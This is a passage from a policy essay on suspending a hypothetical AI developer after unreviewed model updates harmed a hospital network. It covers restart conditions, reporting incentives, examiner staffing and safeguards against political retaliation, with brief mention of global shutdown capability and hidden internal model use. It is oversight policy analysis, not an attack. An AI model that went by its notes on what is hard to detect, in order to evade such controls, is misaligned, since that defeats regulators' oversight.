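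| The hospital network model | Stops, and hospitals go back to their previous system | It caused the incident |
| Other services that existing customers depend on | Continue for 90 days on an older version that outsiders have tested; the regulator can extend this | Sudden withdrawal could do harm |
| Security repairs | Continue, with a person approving each change | A halt shouldn't make the models easier to steal |
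| Safety research | Continues for listed experiments with a fixed allowance of computing power | It may be necessary for finding and fixing faults |

Stopping AI training is easier in one way than stopping a clinical trial, because engineers can save a partly trained model and resume later, whereas a doctor can't pause a patient's cancer treatment halfway through. Leaving chips idle is expensive, but nobody's health depends on finishing the run. *The Closing Window* (2026) also argues that not training a dangerous model would cost far less than trying to contain its abilities afterwards.

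Protecting customers during a suspension would be harder. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that AI systems increasingly serve as critical infrastructure, so a failure can spread across organizations. It suggests tools that return a system to a "known-safe" earlier version. At Larkfield, however, that version might be one of the 170 that nobody reviewed in time. Outside examiners would have to test it first, and some customers might lose service for a few days.

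Larkfield should not decide on its own which services qualify for an exception. OHRP left similar decisions to the New York institute even though it had just criticized the people who would make them. A developer would be even more tempted to call a profitable service essential. Larkfield could propose a list of exceptions, but the regulator should approve it after hearing from the customers.

### The proof that restarts the work

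Hopkins got its assurance back for promising to improve, and the New York institute had to wait until it had carried out a long list of actions. A better design would ask for proof that the new system works, but would let activities restart one by one. For Larkfield, the regulator could require the following:

1. Outside engineers reproduce the hospital failure on the old version and confirm that the repaired version avoids it.
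2. Larkfield reviews the 170 neglected updates, starting with those that could do the most damage.
3. It changes its systems so that no update can go into use without the review team's approval.
4. It hires enough reviewers to examine updates without a backlog.
5. The review team passes a test in which examiners secretly submit 20 updates containing serious faults. It must catch at least 18.

Normal service to existing customers could resume after the first two steps, ordinary internal use after the fourth, and training and new releases after the fifth. A team that catches 95% of such faults would pass the test about 92% of the time, while a team that catches half would pass about once in 5,000 attempts. The test would cover only the kinds of fault examiners can think of, but it would still reveal more than meeting minutes or training certificates. Reviewing the riskiest updates first, without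 a short deadline, should also prevent the rush that led to careless meetings at Hopkins.

The regulator needs deadlines too, since OHRP kept both Hopkins and the New York institute waiting for months. It should give Larkfield its conditions with the order and reply within ten working days whenever the company submits evidence. If the regulator missed that deadline, Larkfield could ask a court to order it to decide.

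After the restart, Larkfield would send monthly reports for a year, as Hopkins did at first. In them, Larkfield should state how many updates it put into use, how many the team rejected and how often managers tried to overrule a rejection. ARI also wants quarterly reports on how far each developer has automated its AI research, and notice of any major change within four business days. Permanent teams of government examiners, like those the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks, could check whether the reports were true.

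### Grants, bystanders, rivals and safety work

Withdrawing a developer's licence would be harder to enforce than withdrawing a hospital's assurance, because a developer doesn't depend on federal research money. When OHRP acts against a hospital, the agencies that pay for the research enforce the order by withholding funds, but nobody would automatically stop paying Larkfield. Airlines and drug companies don't live on grants either, and they still need the government's approval for new aircraft and medicines. Larkfield would struggle to hide a large training run because it needs chips, electricity and paying customers on a huge scale, and all of these leave records. A small run, or secret internal use of a finished model, would be much easier to hide, which is a good reason to have examiners inside the company.

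The people harmed may also be strangers to the company. Ellen Roche had signed a consent form, though a bad one, while the hospital patients had never heard of Larkfield. This strengthens the case for a halt, because people can't refuse a risk they don't know about, but it also makes exceptions harder to design. OHRP could ask whether staying in a trial was in a particular patient's interests, but keeping Larkfield's services running might help some people and endanger others. The regulator would have to weigh those interests itself, as a nuclear regulator does when deciding whether a plant may keep operating.

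Rivals would keep working while Larkfield was suspended, and if they were less careful, a more dangerous company could take the lead. American rivals would need the same licence and face the same inspections, so they would gain little by skipping reviews. The threat of suspension would also work largely because Larkfield would fear falling behind them. If Larkfield were four months ahead, it would keep its lead after a two-month suspension but not after one of 567 days.

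Foreign rivals are a more serious difficulty. Thomas would bar American cloud companies from offering foreign models that fail to meet domestic rules, though he accepts that determined users would still get access. This would protect the American market but wouldn't slow development abroad. *The Closing Window* describes a broader arrangement in which countries ban training above a certain scale and use monitoring devices on chips to check that others comply. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the ability to stop AI development worldwide an "Off Switch" and recommends that governments build it before they need it. Suspending one careless company doesn't require anything so ambitious, but governments would worry less about falling behind if they had agreed to similar licensing rules.

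Finally, a halt might stop safety work. Researchers often need to train or run a model to understand why it misbehaves, and some would leave if they had nothing to do for months. The exception for listed experiments would let some of this work continue, but companies could abuse it, since work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too. An outside panel could approve each experiment, and Larkfield could promise not to use the resulting models in products until the suspension ended. Some useful safety work would still stop, but letting the company train freely is a poor way to make use of the safety team's research if managers can ignore its findings.

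### Honest audits

The New York institute's own audits supplied much of the case for halting its research. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake of using a developer's own findings against it. Suppose Larkfield's safety team had discovered the skipped reviews before anyone died. If reporting them guaranteed a two-month halt, while hiding them carried a 10% chance of being caught and halted for six months, the company could expect to lose two months by reporting and only 0.6 months by staying silent. Reporting would lead to the shorter expected halt only if the chance of being caught were above one in three.

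The law could change this by ruling out suspension for a fault that the company itself finds, reports promptly and corrects on schedule, unless people are in immediate danger. Reporting would then be in the company's interest even if discovery was unlikely. Beyond Training cites a similar argument by Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU to separate incident reporting from liability, as aviation does.

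ARI's wording may give developers too little protection. Under it, no developer would face a penalty for "a truthful disclosure alone", but the regulator could still penalize the company heavily for the fault it disclosed. Full immunity would be too broad, because Larkfield could skip 170 reviews, confess after the deaths and avoid any penalty. Protection should cover only faults that a company reports before an incident or inspection exposes them, and should end if the company keeps repeating them.

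### Enough examiners

OHRP's compliance division was too small to handle two cases like New York's at once. An AI regulator with so few staff could threaten to suspend Larkfield, but could hardly inspect it, approve exceptions and judge its repairs while monitoring its competitors. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

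If the regulator assigned 12 examiners to each of five developers, it would need 60. If half were engineers paid $1 million a year, which Thomas gives as a rough benchmark for good ones, and the rest were paid $250,000, salaries would total $37.5 million a year. That is more than five times OHRP's usual budget. But if each developer spent $10 billion on AI over three years, the salaries would equal about 0.2% of the developers' combined yearly spending. Thomas would raise the money through a charge on companies that supply computing power, which would protect the regulator from budget cuts by Congress.

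He doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn $1 million, so he prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. ARI wants government examiners to do all the checking at first, because no healthy market of independent evaluators exists yet. The private body could probably hire faster, but it might treat developers more gently because they would help choose its board. Under either plan, the government would have the final power to suspend a developer and would need enough experts of its own to recognize a bad recommendation.

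### The university funding freezes of 2025

In 2025, the Trump administration showed how a government can use research money to pressure an entire university. After Harvard rejected demands to change its governance and policies, the administration froze and then terminated billions of dollars in grants. Good Morning America's *Judge blocks Trump's $2.2 billion Harvard funding freeze* (2025) put the total at $2.2 billion, while The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) gave nearly $2.7 billion.

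The administration said it was responding to antisemitism on campus. Federal judge Allison Burroughs ruled in September 2025 that the cuts were illegal retaliation and that the administration had "used antisemitism as a smokescreen". She found that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews (Casey and Thanawala, 2026, *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*). The AAUP, a professors' association that also sued, called the cuts part of an attempt at "ideological control" of the university.

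The government appealed. At a hearing in October 2026, its lawyer, Michael Velchik, argued that the case was a contract dispute that belonged in a different court, and that the grants allowed the government to end funding "for any policy reason". One of the three appeals judges, Sandra Lynch, objected that "there are no findings. There was no investigation."

OHRP also stopped studies at Hopkins in which it had found nothing wrong. But it had inspected the university, listed the faults it found and asked it to correct them. A law for AI developers should require the regulator to do the same. The regulator would have to publish its findings, leaving out trade secrets and details that might help attackers, and could demand only changes that addressed those findings. Larkfield might have to hire more reviewers, for example, but not change how its models answer questions about the president.

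Courts would need to enforce those limits quickly. In her final order, Burroughs (2025, *Judgment*) barred the government from freezing Harvard's funds again in retaliation for protected speech, or over alleged discrimination without following the procedures in civil rights law. But her first ruling came about five months after Harvard rejected the government's demands. Several other universities changed their policies or offered the government compensation to avoid further sanctions, according to MTSU (Middle Tennessee State University). A developer that was losing some of its lead every week might give in even sooner, so a court should have to decide within days whether a suspension can continue.

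Judges won't always agree on what counts as retaliation, as Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon showed. As another safeguard, Thomas would give rule-making and most inspections to a nonprofit board that only its own members could change, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. But his plan leaves suspensions to the government supervisor. The board would offer more protection if the supervisor could suspend a company only after the board had published findings of serious violations. The supervisor would still need an exception for emergencies, with the 72-hour limit that ARI proposes.

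### The safety team's position

If Larkfield's head of safety review had learned, a day before the hospital update went out, that nobody had examined it, her chances of stopping the release would have depended on the kind of sanction the company feared.

If officials could act only against an imminent catastrophe, the product manager could reply that a network tool was far less dangerous than that. If they could suspend the company over any missed review, even one it reported itself, he might tell her to stop looking for them. Her position would be strongest if the company risked suspension for repeatedly skipping reviews but was protected when it reported and corrected faults. She could then point out that a three-day delay would do little harm, while releasing the update might endanger the company's licence.

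She would also need some authority of her own. Thomas proposes licensed safety officers who would sign off on evaluations and could warn the regulator's board directly. If the law required her signature on each update, the product manager couldn't simply overrule her. A licence that other developers recognized would also make it easier to find another job if Larkfield punished her for refusing to sign. The Office for Human Research Protections' *Determination Letter* (2023) says that the institute in New York created a post for a director of its participant-protection programme, who would report directly to the official responsible for the assurance. That lets safety staff bypass middle managers, but they still depend on the person at the top.

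If the person responsible for approving updates could lose her licence over one bad update but faced no penalty for delaying 50 harmless ones, she would probably demand too much paperwork, as many IRB offices did after 1999. The regulator could limit this by publishing a list of minor changes that one reviewer can approve alone, as HHS does for low-risk research. It could also check how long reviews take and how many harmless updates the team rejects.
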